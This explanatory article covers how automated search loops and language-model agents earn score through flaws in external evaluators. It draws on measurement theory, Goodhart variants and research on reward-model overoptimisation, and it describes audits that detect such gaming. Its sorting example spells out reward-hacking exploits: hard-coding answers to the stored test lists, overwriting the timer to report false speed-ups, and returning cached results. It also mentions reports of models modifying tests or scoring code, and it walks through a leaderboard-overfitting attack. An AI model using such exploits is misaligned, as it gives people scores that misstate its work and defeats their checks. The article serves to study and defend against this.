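# How automated search exploits external evaluators, and which audits detect it

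## What a search loop optimises when someone else does the scoring

An automated search loop proposes candidate solutions to a problem, has a checker score them, keeps the best and repeats. Engineers and mathematicians use such loops, usually with a large language model writing the candidates, to look for faster code, better ways of training AI models and new mathematical constructions. The checker is often an *external evaluator*, meaning one built separately from the loop, such as a test suite, a simulator, a timer, a benchmark's grading script or a second model acting as judge. The *target* is the quality that the people running the search want. The loop optimises only the score, which can rise without any improvement in the target.

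Most of what follows uses one invented example. A company wants to speed up a program that sorts long lists of numbers, so it uses a language model to rewrite the program. The evaluator runs each rewrite on five stored lists, compares the output with five stored answers and reads a timer. A rewrite that gets any list wrong scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that takes half the time scores 2. The company wants a program that sorts any list correctly and quickly on its machines, but the evaluator checks only the output for five lists and the timer reading.

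### One cycle, in three kinds of loop

The simplest loop is best-of-N sampling. The model produces N independent rewrites, say a hundred, the evaluator scores them all, and the loop returns the one with the highest score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats this and more elaborate systems as attempts to return the run with the highest evaluator score, *e*, among all the runs the system's resources allow. The search does not use true quality, *q*, which Akhbari takes to be uncomputable in practice. This assumption is reasonable, because a system that could compute *q* could maximise it directly and would not need *e*.

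Evolutionary program search feeds the scores back into the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in which a fast language model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies better ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its cycle. The system keeps a population of programs, and in each generation a language model edits some of the higher-scoring ones into new versions. The evaluator, typically code that the user wrote, runs each new version and gives it a numerical score. In the sorting case, later rewrites start from a rewrite that scored 1.3, so they inherit whatever produced that score, even if it was accidental.

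Georgiev and colleagues mostly ran AlphaEvolve in a "search mode", where each program is itself a search procedure with a fixed time limit, for example 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then start a search that takes little compute to try millions of constructions, which gives the system many more chances to hit any flaw in the scoring function.

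The third kind is the "autoresearch" loop, named after *autoresearch*, a small code repository that Karpathy released in March 2026. One file holds the data preparation and the evaluation, and is labelled "do not modify". The AI agent edits a second file, which contains the model and its training procedure. In each experiment, the agent trains a small language model for five minutes and then tests how well it predicts text kept out of its training data. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it otherwise. It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows the same keep-or-revert rule and has the agent change one variable at a time, which makes it easier to trace a gain to an edit but doesn't show whether anybody wanted that gain.

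All these designs freeze the evaluator, but some enforce this more strictly than others. Karpathy's label is an instruction to the agent. The loop in *TDAD* (2026), which improves a tool for coding agents, makes its evaluation script read-only and checks it against a digital fingerprint. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems, lets the model edit only four functions, and its evaluator recomputes the score of every candidate those functions return.

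Freezing an evaluator prevents the search from changing its code but doesn't correct the mistakes already in it. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system, lists "meaningless progress" among the problems. For example, a candidate returns a value of an unexpected type and receives a high score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the success of the autoresearch pattern to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", because the loss on the validation data either fell or did not. The signal is unambiguous in that sense, but it doesn't show why the loss fell. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, more carefully states that the system "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness".

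### Four ways for the score to rise

The original sorting program takes 10 seconds on the five lists. The loop then reports a rewrite that takes 8 seconds, for a score of 1.25. At least four things could explain this result.

The rewrite may simply be faster. The model replaced a wasteful step with a better one, and every list now takes less time.

A rewrite can also seem faster because its timing was lucky. Running times vary because other jobs compete for the same processor and memory, so a rewrite that is no faster than the original will sometimes record a shorter time because the machine was less busy. A loop that tries hundreds of rewrites and keeps the shortest time selects for these lucky runs. The same thing can happen wherever the test is small. *TDAD*'s loop scored each version on 5 to 25 software bugs, and with five bugs, one lucky fix raises the score by 20 percentage points.

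A third possibility is that the rewrite special-cases the five lists. It checks the length and first few numbers of its input, and when they match a stored list, it returns an answer written into the code. All five outputs are correct. On any list that doesn't match, the program uses the old method at the old speed.

Finally, the rewrite may have changed how time is measured. If the candidate runs in the same process as the timer, its code can replace the timing function with one that reports four-fifths of the real time, even though the sorting is as slow as before.

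Special-casing and clock-changing are *exploits*, meaning they earn score through a flaw in the evaluator rather than through the target. Changing the clock is also *tampering*, because it alters the evaluator or something it relies on. *Reward hacking* is the AI literature's general term for earning the score without doing the intended task. Three simple checks distinguish the four cases.

| Why the score rose | Same test again | A sixth list | A clock outside the program's reach |
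|---|---|---|---|
| Faster program | gain stays | gain stays | gain stays |
| Lucky timing | gain mostly goes | gain mostly goes | gain mostly goes |
| Special-casing | gain stays | gain goes | gain stays |
| Changed clock | gain stays | gain stays | gain goes |

Rerunning the same test exposes only lucky scores, because both exploits reproduce perfectly. In measurement theory, lucky timings are a failure of *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates rather than chance error. Exploits are a failure of *validity*, the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the target. An evaluator can return the same figure to the millisecond on every run and still be timing the wrong thing.

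### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists and social scientists met this problem long before anyone automated it. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found an apparently stable statistical relation between the British public's demand for money, its income and interest rates. The Bank used his result as one argument for giving up direct limits on lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that such relations became unreliable in most developed countries at the time, and almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. He turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure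 on it "for control purposes".

According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), the American social scientist Donald Campbell had noted the problem earlier. Under Campbell's law, the more weight a social statistic carries in decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test, much as a program can special-case the five lists.

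"When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is the sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it, following a formulation by Hoskin, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

None of the three sentences gives a mechanism that applies directly to software. Campbell's comes closest, but its mechanism depends on people having pay and careers at stake, which isn't true of a best-of-N sampler.

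### The mechanisms, matched to the timer

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write *G* for the true goal and *M* for the metric. They imagine a "regulator" who cannot observe *G* and so accepts only states in which *M* reaches some threshold. They distinguish four ways in which the link between *G* and *M* can fail.

Noise in the metric is enough to cause *regressional* Goodhart. In the simplest model, *M* is *G* plus a normally distributed error. A candidate with a very high *M* probably has both a high *G* and a high error, so its true value will tend to fall short of its score. The lucky timing is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, though the accepted candidates are still better on average than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the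 example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. Special-casing is another example. For the sorting programs people ordinarily write, speed on five lists is good evidence of speed on a sixth, because the code treats all lists alike. A hard enough search moves beyond these programs to ones for which speed on the five lists is no longer good evidence. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

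In the *causal* variant, someone's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. In one subtype, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the metric directly without affecting the goal. Changing the clock is an example, as is a teacher altering grades.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In the standard story, possibly a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Whether a search loop fits the label depends on what writes the candidates. Random edits have no goals, but a language-model agent told to raise the score is much closer to the cobra breeders. If that agent rewrites the timer, the case is both adversarial and causal, an overlap Manheim and Garrabrant allow for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an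 early experimental study of optimisation against a learned scorer, set the adversarial variant aside because its models were too weak for such strategies. That reason no longer holds. By late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, had cited an outside evaluator's reports of models "modifying the tests or scoring code".

The damage depends on how large the errors can get. In the same additive model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed, but when very large errors are common enough, score and goal can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates. Ordinary timing noise on a sorting program comes to a few per cent, perhaps more on a busy machine. A doctored clock can show a speed-up of any size, even a million-fold, so exploits of this sort will tend to fill the top of the ranking if the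 loop can reach them.

### Why no intent is necessary

Selection can produce an exploit even when the model doesn't intend one. Suppose one rewrite in a thousand contains an accidental bug: it leaves the sorted list in a shared cache and returns the cached copy on the timed run. Among 3,000 rewrites, the chance of at least one such bug is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, and if its score beats those of the sound rewrites, the loop returns it as the winner. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change during this process. In the usual account of reward hacking, by contrast, a model learns an exploit during training because it brings reward. Akhbari calls the loss from this kind of selection the "overfitting tax" and notes that in an evolutionary loop it depends on the total number of runs evaluated, so spreading the same budget over more generations need not reduce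 it.

Capable models make exploits more likely, because they can read an evaluator's code and write an exploit deliberately. But the person reading the score needs to know whether it means what it appears to mean, and the model's state of mind doesn't affect that. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, bases its definition of cheating on this view. Hamin and Edelman wrote for CAISI in 2025 that a model cheats when it takes advantage of "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation", with a solution that "subverts the validity of the measurement". According to a companion NIST page, CAISI considers whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent and does not try to establish whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was doing so. Under this definition, the cached list counts as cheating if a model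 produced it, whether or not it was a bug, but the lucky timing does not, even though it misleads the company just as much.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead defines cheating as actions outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules, taken to reach a goal by a shortcut, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It also uses the word "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". A definition based on rules suits questions about a model's conduct. CAISI's definition is better for deciding whether to believe a score, but evaluators can apply it only if they know what they intended to measure. For example, if the company only ever sorts those same five lists, a program with the answers written into it is not an exploit.

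## Theory: how chance error inflates the winner's score

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century for exams and mental tests, splits every score into two parts:

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T, the *true score*, is the average a candidate would get over endless runs of the same test, and E is the chance error of one run. E averages zero and is uncorrelated with T. In the sorting example, T is a rewrite's average speed-up on the five stored lists, and E comes from whatever else the machine was doing during the run.

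A candidate's true score can differ from its real quality, since a program with the five answers written into it also has a very high true score. For the next few calculations, we assume that the evaluator measures what the company wants, so T is also the candidate's real quality.

Since T and E are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of X, and reliability is T's share:

ρ = var(T) / var(X)

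Nobody can observe T, but the company can easily estimate ρ by timing every rewrite twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores equals ρ because the two runs have only the true scores in common.

When T and E are both normally distributed, a candidate with score x has an expected true score of

E[T | X = x] = μ + ρ(x − μ)

where μ is the average over all candidates. The best straight-line prediction of T from X has a slope of cov(T, X)/var(X). The error contributes nothing to that covariance, which leaves var(T)/var(X), or ρ, and for normal variables the straight line is exact. So with a reliability of 0.5, a candidate that scores 4 points above the average is really about 2 points above it.

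### How much of the winner's lead is luck

The formula also holds for the winner of a search. Given the winner's own score, the lower scores of the other candidates carry no further information about its quality, as long as the candidates and their errors are independent. *Selection inflation*, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its expected true value, is therefore

(1 − ρ)(E[X_max] − μ)

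The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean when N is 10, 2.5 when N is 100 and 3.2 when N is 1,000. Larger searches therefore inflate the winner's score more, but the inflation grows slowly.

Suppose the true quality and the error of 1,000 rewrites each have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and a reliability of 0.5. The winner scores about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, which is 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 units, but its true quality is only about 2.3 units above the average. If one unit is 2 per cent of the running time, the loop reports a saving of about 9 per cent and the company gets less than 5 per cent.

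The search was still worth running, since a rewrite picked at random would have saved nothing on average. The best of the 1,000 rewrites has a true saving of about 3.2, and selecting on noisy scores achieved about 70 per cent of that. In this model the fraction is always √ρ.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* by Smith and Winkler (2006). In their simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and each is given an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, it is 0.54, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.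 The paper originally gave this figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 because of an error in their simulation.

The remedy is to shrink the estimates towards the average, as the regression formula does. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of options to estimate how far to shrink each one. When all the candidates' scores are equally reliable, shrinking corrects the company's estimate of the winner without changing the ranking, but when some scores are noisier than others, it can also change which candidate wins.

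### Why reliability falls as a search converges

Reliability depends on the candidates as well as the evaluator. Early in a search, the rewrites differ a great deal. Later, most are small edits of the same good program, so their true speeds are close together. Reliability then falls because the timer is as noisy as before.

If the true spread falls to 0.2 and the error stays at 1, reliability drops from 0.5 to 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. The best of 1,000 rewrites still scores about 3.3 above the average, but its true advantage is only about 0.13. At 2 per cent per unit, the measured saving is 6.6 per cent, of which only about 0.25 per cent is real.

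| 1,000 candidates, error of 1 per run | Reliability | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: true spread 1 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Late: true spread 0.2 | 0.04 | 3.3 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Late: 100 runs averaged per candidate | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

A keep-or-revert loop has a further problem if it stores the winner's lucky score as the score to beat. If that score is 3.3, a new rewrite that is truly one unit better than average needs an error above 2.3 to replace the winner, which happens about once in a hundred tries. The loop then rejects real improvements because the winner happened to be timed when the machine was quiet. Timing the winner again alongside each new rewrite removes the problem.

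### What repeat measurements buy

Averaging k independent runs divides the error variance by k and leaves the true variance alone. Putting that into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the late search, where ρ is about 0.04, raising reliability back to 0.8 takes 100 runs per candidate. The winner's score then falls from 3.3 to 0.72, which looks worse on a progress chart, but the winner's true value rises from 0.13 to 0.58.

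That is 100,000 runs instead of 1,000. A company limited to 1,000 runs can still do much better by testing fewer candidates more times each. If it times 25 rewrites 40 times each, the winner's expected true value is about 0.31, more than twice what it gets from timing 1,000 rewrites once. Early in the search, when the true spread is 1, the same change lowers the winner's expected true value from 2.3 to about 1.9. The number of repeats should therefore rise as the candidates become more alike.

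The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that each run's error is independent. If a machine runs hot all afternoon, every repeat that afternoon shares the same error, and averaging won't remove it. Repeats also won't help if the test set happens to favor one candidate, which can easily happen when the set is only five software bugs. A search loop that gets feedback from a fixed test can also overfit to that test, which is a separate problem from one-off luck.

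### Only the top of the ranking counts

The arithmetic so far assumes that errors are normally distributed and change from run to run. But a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers, usually gives the same text the same score every time, so repeated scoring can't average out its mistakes. In the work discussed from here on, "error" means any gap between score and true quality, whether or not it changes from run to run.

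Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a standard identity for best-of-N sampling that holds for errors of any shape. Rank all possible candidates by score and write u for a candidate's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the candidates at position u. The expected true quality of the winner among N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

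The chance that all N candidates fall below position u is u^N. Differentiating this gives N·u^(N−1), the probability density of the winner's position. The integral averages quality over the winner's possible positions, weighted by this density. For N = 1, the density is flat, so V(1) is the average quality. For N = 64, about half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile, and for N = 1,000, half lies in the top 0.07 per cent. Rescaling the scores doesn't change V(N), because only their order matters.

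Suppose, for illustration, that quality rises in step with rank, Q(u) = u, for the lower 99 per cent of candidates, and that the top 1 per cent are worthless programs that tampered with the clock. A single random candidate is then worth 0.49 on average. The winner of 10 is worth 0.81 on average, the highest for any number of candidates. The average falls to 0.36 for the winner of 100 and almost to zero for the winner of 1,000.

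Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can fall with N only if Q turns downward somewhere, and that V never has more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, the company can stop at the first N where adding another candidate no longer helps, because no larger search will do better. A defect in the top fraction δ of the ranking has almost no visible effect until N reaches about 1/δ.

### Three kinds of error tail

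Gui and colleagues explain what makes Q bend for scores of the form S = R + ε, where R is a true quality with an upper limit and ε is an independent error. This is the same sum as X = T + E, except that R is the target itself.

A very high score has two competing explanations. The candidate may be good and have had a large error, or it may be bad and have had a slightly larger one. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. Suppose half the candidates are good, with a quality of 1, and the rest are bad, with a quality of 0. Applying Bayes' rule to four kinds of error gives the probability that a candidate with a given score is good:

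| Score | Gaussian error, SD 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom | Gaussian error, SD 1 if good and 2 if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | about 0 |
| 100 | about 100% | 73% | 51% | about 0 |

With Gaussian (normal) errors, the probability of an error falls by a larger factor with each extra unit of size. A higher score is therefore stronger evidence of quality, and the winner's quality rises towards the maximum as N grows. It rises slowly because the top score grows only with the square root of log N. A search of realistic size will never produce a score of 10 in this column.

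When errors follow a Laplace distribution, an extra unit of error is equally unlikely whether the error is already 3 or 100. Beyond a certain point, a higher score therefore gives no further information about a candidate's quality. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's quality levels off above the average, and adding more has no further effect on it.

With heavy-tailed errors such as Student-t, extreme errors are common enough that a good candidate's head start of 1 hardly matters at a score of 100, and the winner is then no better than a random draw. The search does help at first, so there is a best number of candidates, which Gui and colleagues calculate to be 11 for this example. It is 5 with one degree of freedom, which gives a heavier tail, and 22 to 24 with five degrees of freedom. The size of the noise mostly affects how much the search gains at the best number of candidates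 and has little effect on the number itself.

Even if only a small fraction of candidates have heavy-tailed errors and the rest have Gaussian errors, the winner's quality eventually returns to the average. Making that fraction smaller only delays the return. A timer with ordinary noise and a rare bug that makes it report absurd speeds is one example of such an evaluator.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had found the same split between light and heavy tails with a different argument in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In one of their models, a selector accepts any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold, and the error in the score is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average quality of the accepted candidates returns to that of the whole population as the threshold rises. With light-tailed error, their average quality rises without limit, provided quality itself has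 no limit.

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is meant to keep the model where the reward is still accurate. Kwa and colleagues' main result is a proof that this fails when the error is heavy-tailed. For any level of reward and any penalty above zero, some version of the model reaches that reward within that penalty, and in the limit it is no more useful than the original. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. For example, if one answer in a thousand uses a trick worth a million points, the average reward rises by 1,000, although 99.9 per cent of the model's behaviour is unchanged.

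The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and penalty would more likely both keep growing, which could still allow real gains. Capping the reward prevents the catastrophe, but it causes a problem when the target is itself heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would no longer have an incentive to account for very large gains and losses.

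### Errors that are largest for bad candidates

The last column of the table has the worst result, even though all its errors are Gaussian. In this column, bad candidates have errors twice as large as those of good ones. Bad candidates still score lower on average, and a good candidate beats a bad one in about two-thirds of pairs. But nearly all the candidates near the top of the ranking are bad, because only bad candidates have errors large enough to get there. Selecting only the highest scorers is therefore worse than choosing at random.

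Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are Gaussian and their size depends on quality, the winner's quality converges to whichever quality level has the largest errors. This happens because the log-likelihood of a high score s contains an s² term that depends only on the size of the error, while the candidate's quality first enters in the s term, so the s² term dominates when s is large enough. Bad candidates with large errors seem plausible in practice. For example, a sound sorting program takes about the same time on every run, whereas one that mishandles memory may be very slow or, if it skips part of the work, very fast.

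Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same conclusion for problems with right and wrong answers. They treat the search as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores in the two groups are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, a search first improves and later deteriorates when μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. The difference in means decides small searches and the difference in spread decides large ones. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

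n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

This is a leading-order approximation, and it is very sensitive to the spreads. If the means are one unit apart and correct answers have a spread of 1, n* is about 7 when wrong answers have a spread of 1.5 and about 3,000 when they have a spread of 1.25.

Dependence between error and quality is also the weak point in the reassuring half of *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Kwa and colleagues need independence for their light-tailed results and concede that real reward models seem to violate it. They give a counterexample with normally distributed quality, in which only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have any error. That error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all come from the mediocre middle. (They put the limiting quality at 0, the average. By Bayes' rule it should be 1, the upper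 edge of the noisy band, but either way it stops rising.)

### How often this happens

Gui and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated searches of up to 512 candidates. They combined three distributions of true quality, six levels of correlation between score and quality, and nine kinds of error, for 162 settings. Gaussian errors never produced a decline. When true quality was uniformly distributed, the four heaviest-tailed Student-t errors produced a decline at every correlation level. With a lighter-tailed t distribution (30 degrees of freedom), results kept improving up to 512 candidates, although the theory predicts an eventual decline.

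A better evaluator delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best search size from 12 to 32 candidates and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true quality.

Twelve further settings had Gaussian errors whose size varied with quality. In the six where good candidates had the larger errors, every search was still improving at 512. In the six where bad candidates had the larger errors, four searches declined, the worst by 1.94 from its peak. True quality in that simulation ranged from −1.73 to 1.73 with an average of 0, so the search ended up doing worse than random choice would on average. Another of the four declined even though its evaluator ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

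Real reward models did better. In one experiment, a small language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school-level ones, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both the question and the answer in the normal format, none showed a statistically supported decline in the correctness of the selected answers as the search grew. When they received only the answer, one did. Its correctness peaked at a search size of 4 and had fallen 6 percentage points by 256. The loss did not recur when a placeholder replaced the question, so the cause may have been the unusual message format rather than the missing question.

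Gui and colleagues then used a public collection with 32 answers per problem, 13 reward models and five kinds of task. In 6 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the top-ranked eighth of the answers was correct less often than the pool as a whole. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, and the loss was statistically significant for four of the reward models. Selecting with three of those four lowered accuracy from the second candidate onwards, and by 8 to 17 points with 32 candidates. The wrong programs near the top looked polished, in that they were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse and to include a description of the function.

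Starling-7B was one of the worst cases, losing 16.5 points. Kwa and colleagues had examined the same reward model two years earlier. They scored 16,000 texts from a chat model and found that the rewards were approximately normally distributed. They also searched separately for high-scoring strings and found no extreme rewards. Their texts were not Python exercises, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Still, a reassuring distribution of scores didn't prevent the loss, because it doesn't show which candidates are at the top.

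Yano and colleagues seem to find far more trouble, although overall accuracy kept rising in their tests. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. In 71 per cent of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger spread, which is their condition for eventual decline. With one reward model, overall accuracy rose from 32.6 per cent at 32 answers to 37.3 per cent at 8,192. On the subset of problems where hacking occurred, it fell from 15.8 to 3.7 per cent.

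These results are compatible with Gui's "rare" failures. The 71 per cent applies to an endless search, and n* may be far larger than any real search reaches. For one reward model on school-level mathematics, the averages that Yano and colleagues report give an n* of roughly a hundred. For the same reward model on harder problems with a weaker answer-writer, the two spreads are nearly equal, and the reported averages give an n* with hundreds of digits. Gui's tests also average over problems, so gains on most of them can hide a collapse on a few. That average is the right figure for a chatbot that answers many questions, but a discovery loop usually works on one problem, and its owner needs to know whether the collapse happens on that problem.

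The description "rare" is also based on small searches, with 32 candidates per problem in the public collection and 256 in the other experiment. A discovery loop can easily score thousands.

### Checking the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues turn the theory into a check. They rank a pool of candidates by score, then compare the true quality of the top slice, which is known, with that of the whole pool. If the top slice is worse, they limit the size of the search. To avoid being misled by a lucky pool, they use half of the problems to decide whether to limit the search and by how much, and the other half to test whether the limit helps.

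The check predicted well where a limit would help, with an AUC of 0.983. (AUC is the chance that the check gives a case where the limit helps a higher risk score than one where it doesn't.) But ranking accuracy, the share of correct-versus-wrong pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ranking accuracy predicted so well because the reward models in the six bad combinations did little better than chance, or worse, across the whole pool, with accuracies between 39 and 54 per cent. The simulated case with 83 per cent accuracy shows that a failure can be confined to the top of the ranking, but the public data contain no clear example of this. The limits raised correctness by about 9 points in the six bad combinations and by under 1 point across all 65.

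The check needs true labels. The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing. Yano and colleagues propose another rule that works without labels. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and stops the search at the estimated n*. On the hacked problems above, the rule raised accuracy at 8,192 answers from 3.7 to 7.9 per cent and generated 28 per cent fewer answers. The assumption that correct answers score higher on average held in 89 per cent of their cases. It would fail if many candidates exploited the evaluator, because those candidates would form the curve with the higher mean.

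### What one reliability figure leaves out

People who publish a benchmark or a scoring model often give one figure for its reliability, averaged over a broad set of candidates. That figure can mislead late in a search. The same timer had a reliability of 0.5 among varied rewrites and 0.04 among similar ones, so a figure from the start of a search is a poor guide to reliability among its last thousand candidates. Readers need a figure measured on candidates as similar to each other as the ones now competing, and they also need to know how many candidates the loop scored.

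Even an up-to-date average can mislead. In the invented pool with the doctored clocks, the correlation between rank and true quality is 0.94. Its square, about 0.89, is the counterpart of reliability when error means any gap from the target, and most testers would be happy with that. But the winner of 1,000 candidates is worthless, because the top 1 per cent of candidates carry only 1 per cent of the weight in the average and nearly all of it in the search.

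A labelled sample from the top of the ranking addresses this, but only for searches no larger than the pool it came from. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a later decline. If one candidate in 10,000 carries an exploit, 95 per cent of pools of 512 will contain none, while a search through 10,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a flawed measure starts to do damage. The proof supports their claim for searches larger than the labelled pool, but the company can measure the turning point if it falls within the pool.

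## Theory and records of repeated testing on the same data

Timing noise changes on every run, but the five stored lists stay the same, so a rewrite that happens to suit them keeps its advantage in every repeat. Over many rounds, a loop can adapt its rewrites to those lists. This is called *adaptive overfitting*, in which earlier scores on a test guide the choice of later candidates, and the candidates come to fit that test's particular items.

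Classical test theory hides the problem, because it counts a lucky fit to the five lists as part of the true score. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed from it in the 1960s and 1970s, separates the sources of error and treats the test items as a sample from a larger set, here all the lists the company might sort. If every candidate runs r times on each of n items, the error variance when comparing candidates is

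σ²(candidate × item)/n + σ²(run)/(nr)

The first term reflects how much a candidate's relative performance varies from item to item, and the second is run noise. Suppose a rewrite's relative speed varies by 10 per cent from list to list and timing noise is 5 per cent. With five lists and one run of each, the error has a standard deviation of 5 per cent. A thousand runs of each list reduce it only to 4.5 per cent, and reducing it further requires more lists.

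That formula still assumes that nobody chose the candidates by looking at the items. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) list this independence as the first of three conditions for generalising from a benchmark score to new data. The others are that the items are independent draws from one population and that there are enough of them. A search loop breaks the first condition as soon as it uses a score to choose its next candidate. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the inference can still hold under some dependence, but that the margin of error may be much wider.

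### Scoring 56 per cent with random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards that shows how wide the gap between leaderboard score and true performance can get. In a slightly stronger version of the attack, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers and learns only the total score of each submission.

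1. The entrant submits 400 lists of random answers. Each gets about half right, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point.
2. The entrant reverses every answer in the lists that scored below half, so a list with 49.6 per cent becomes one with 50.4. The 400 lists now average 50.4 per cent.
3. For each question, the entrant takes a majority vote of the 400 lists. On average, 201.6 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right on about 56 per cent of the questions.

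The combined list scores 56 per cent every time it is graded on this test, but 50 per cent on any other questions. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, and scores about 54.5 per cent.

When the number of submissions, k, is well below the number of questions, n, the gain is roughly (1/π)√(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that their version also gains on the order of √(k/n), even if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Picking the single highest-scoring list gains far less, because it uses only one of the k scores.

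| Random submissions, 10,000 questions | Best single list | Majority vote after reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what an entrant learns from each submission. It stores the best score so far. When a submission beats that score by more than a fixed margin η, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

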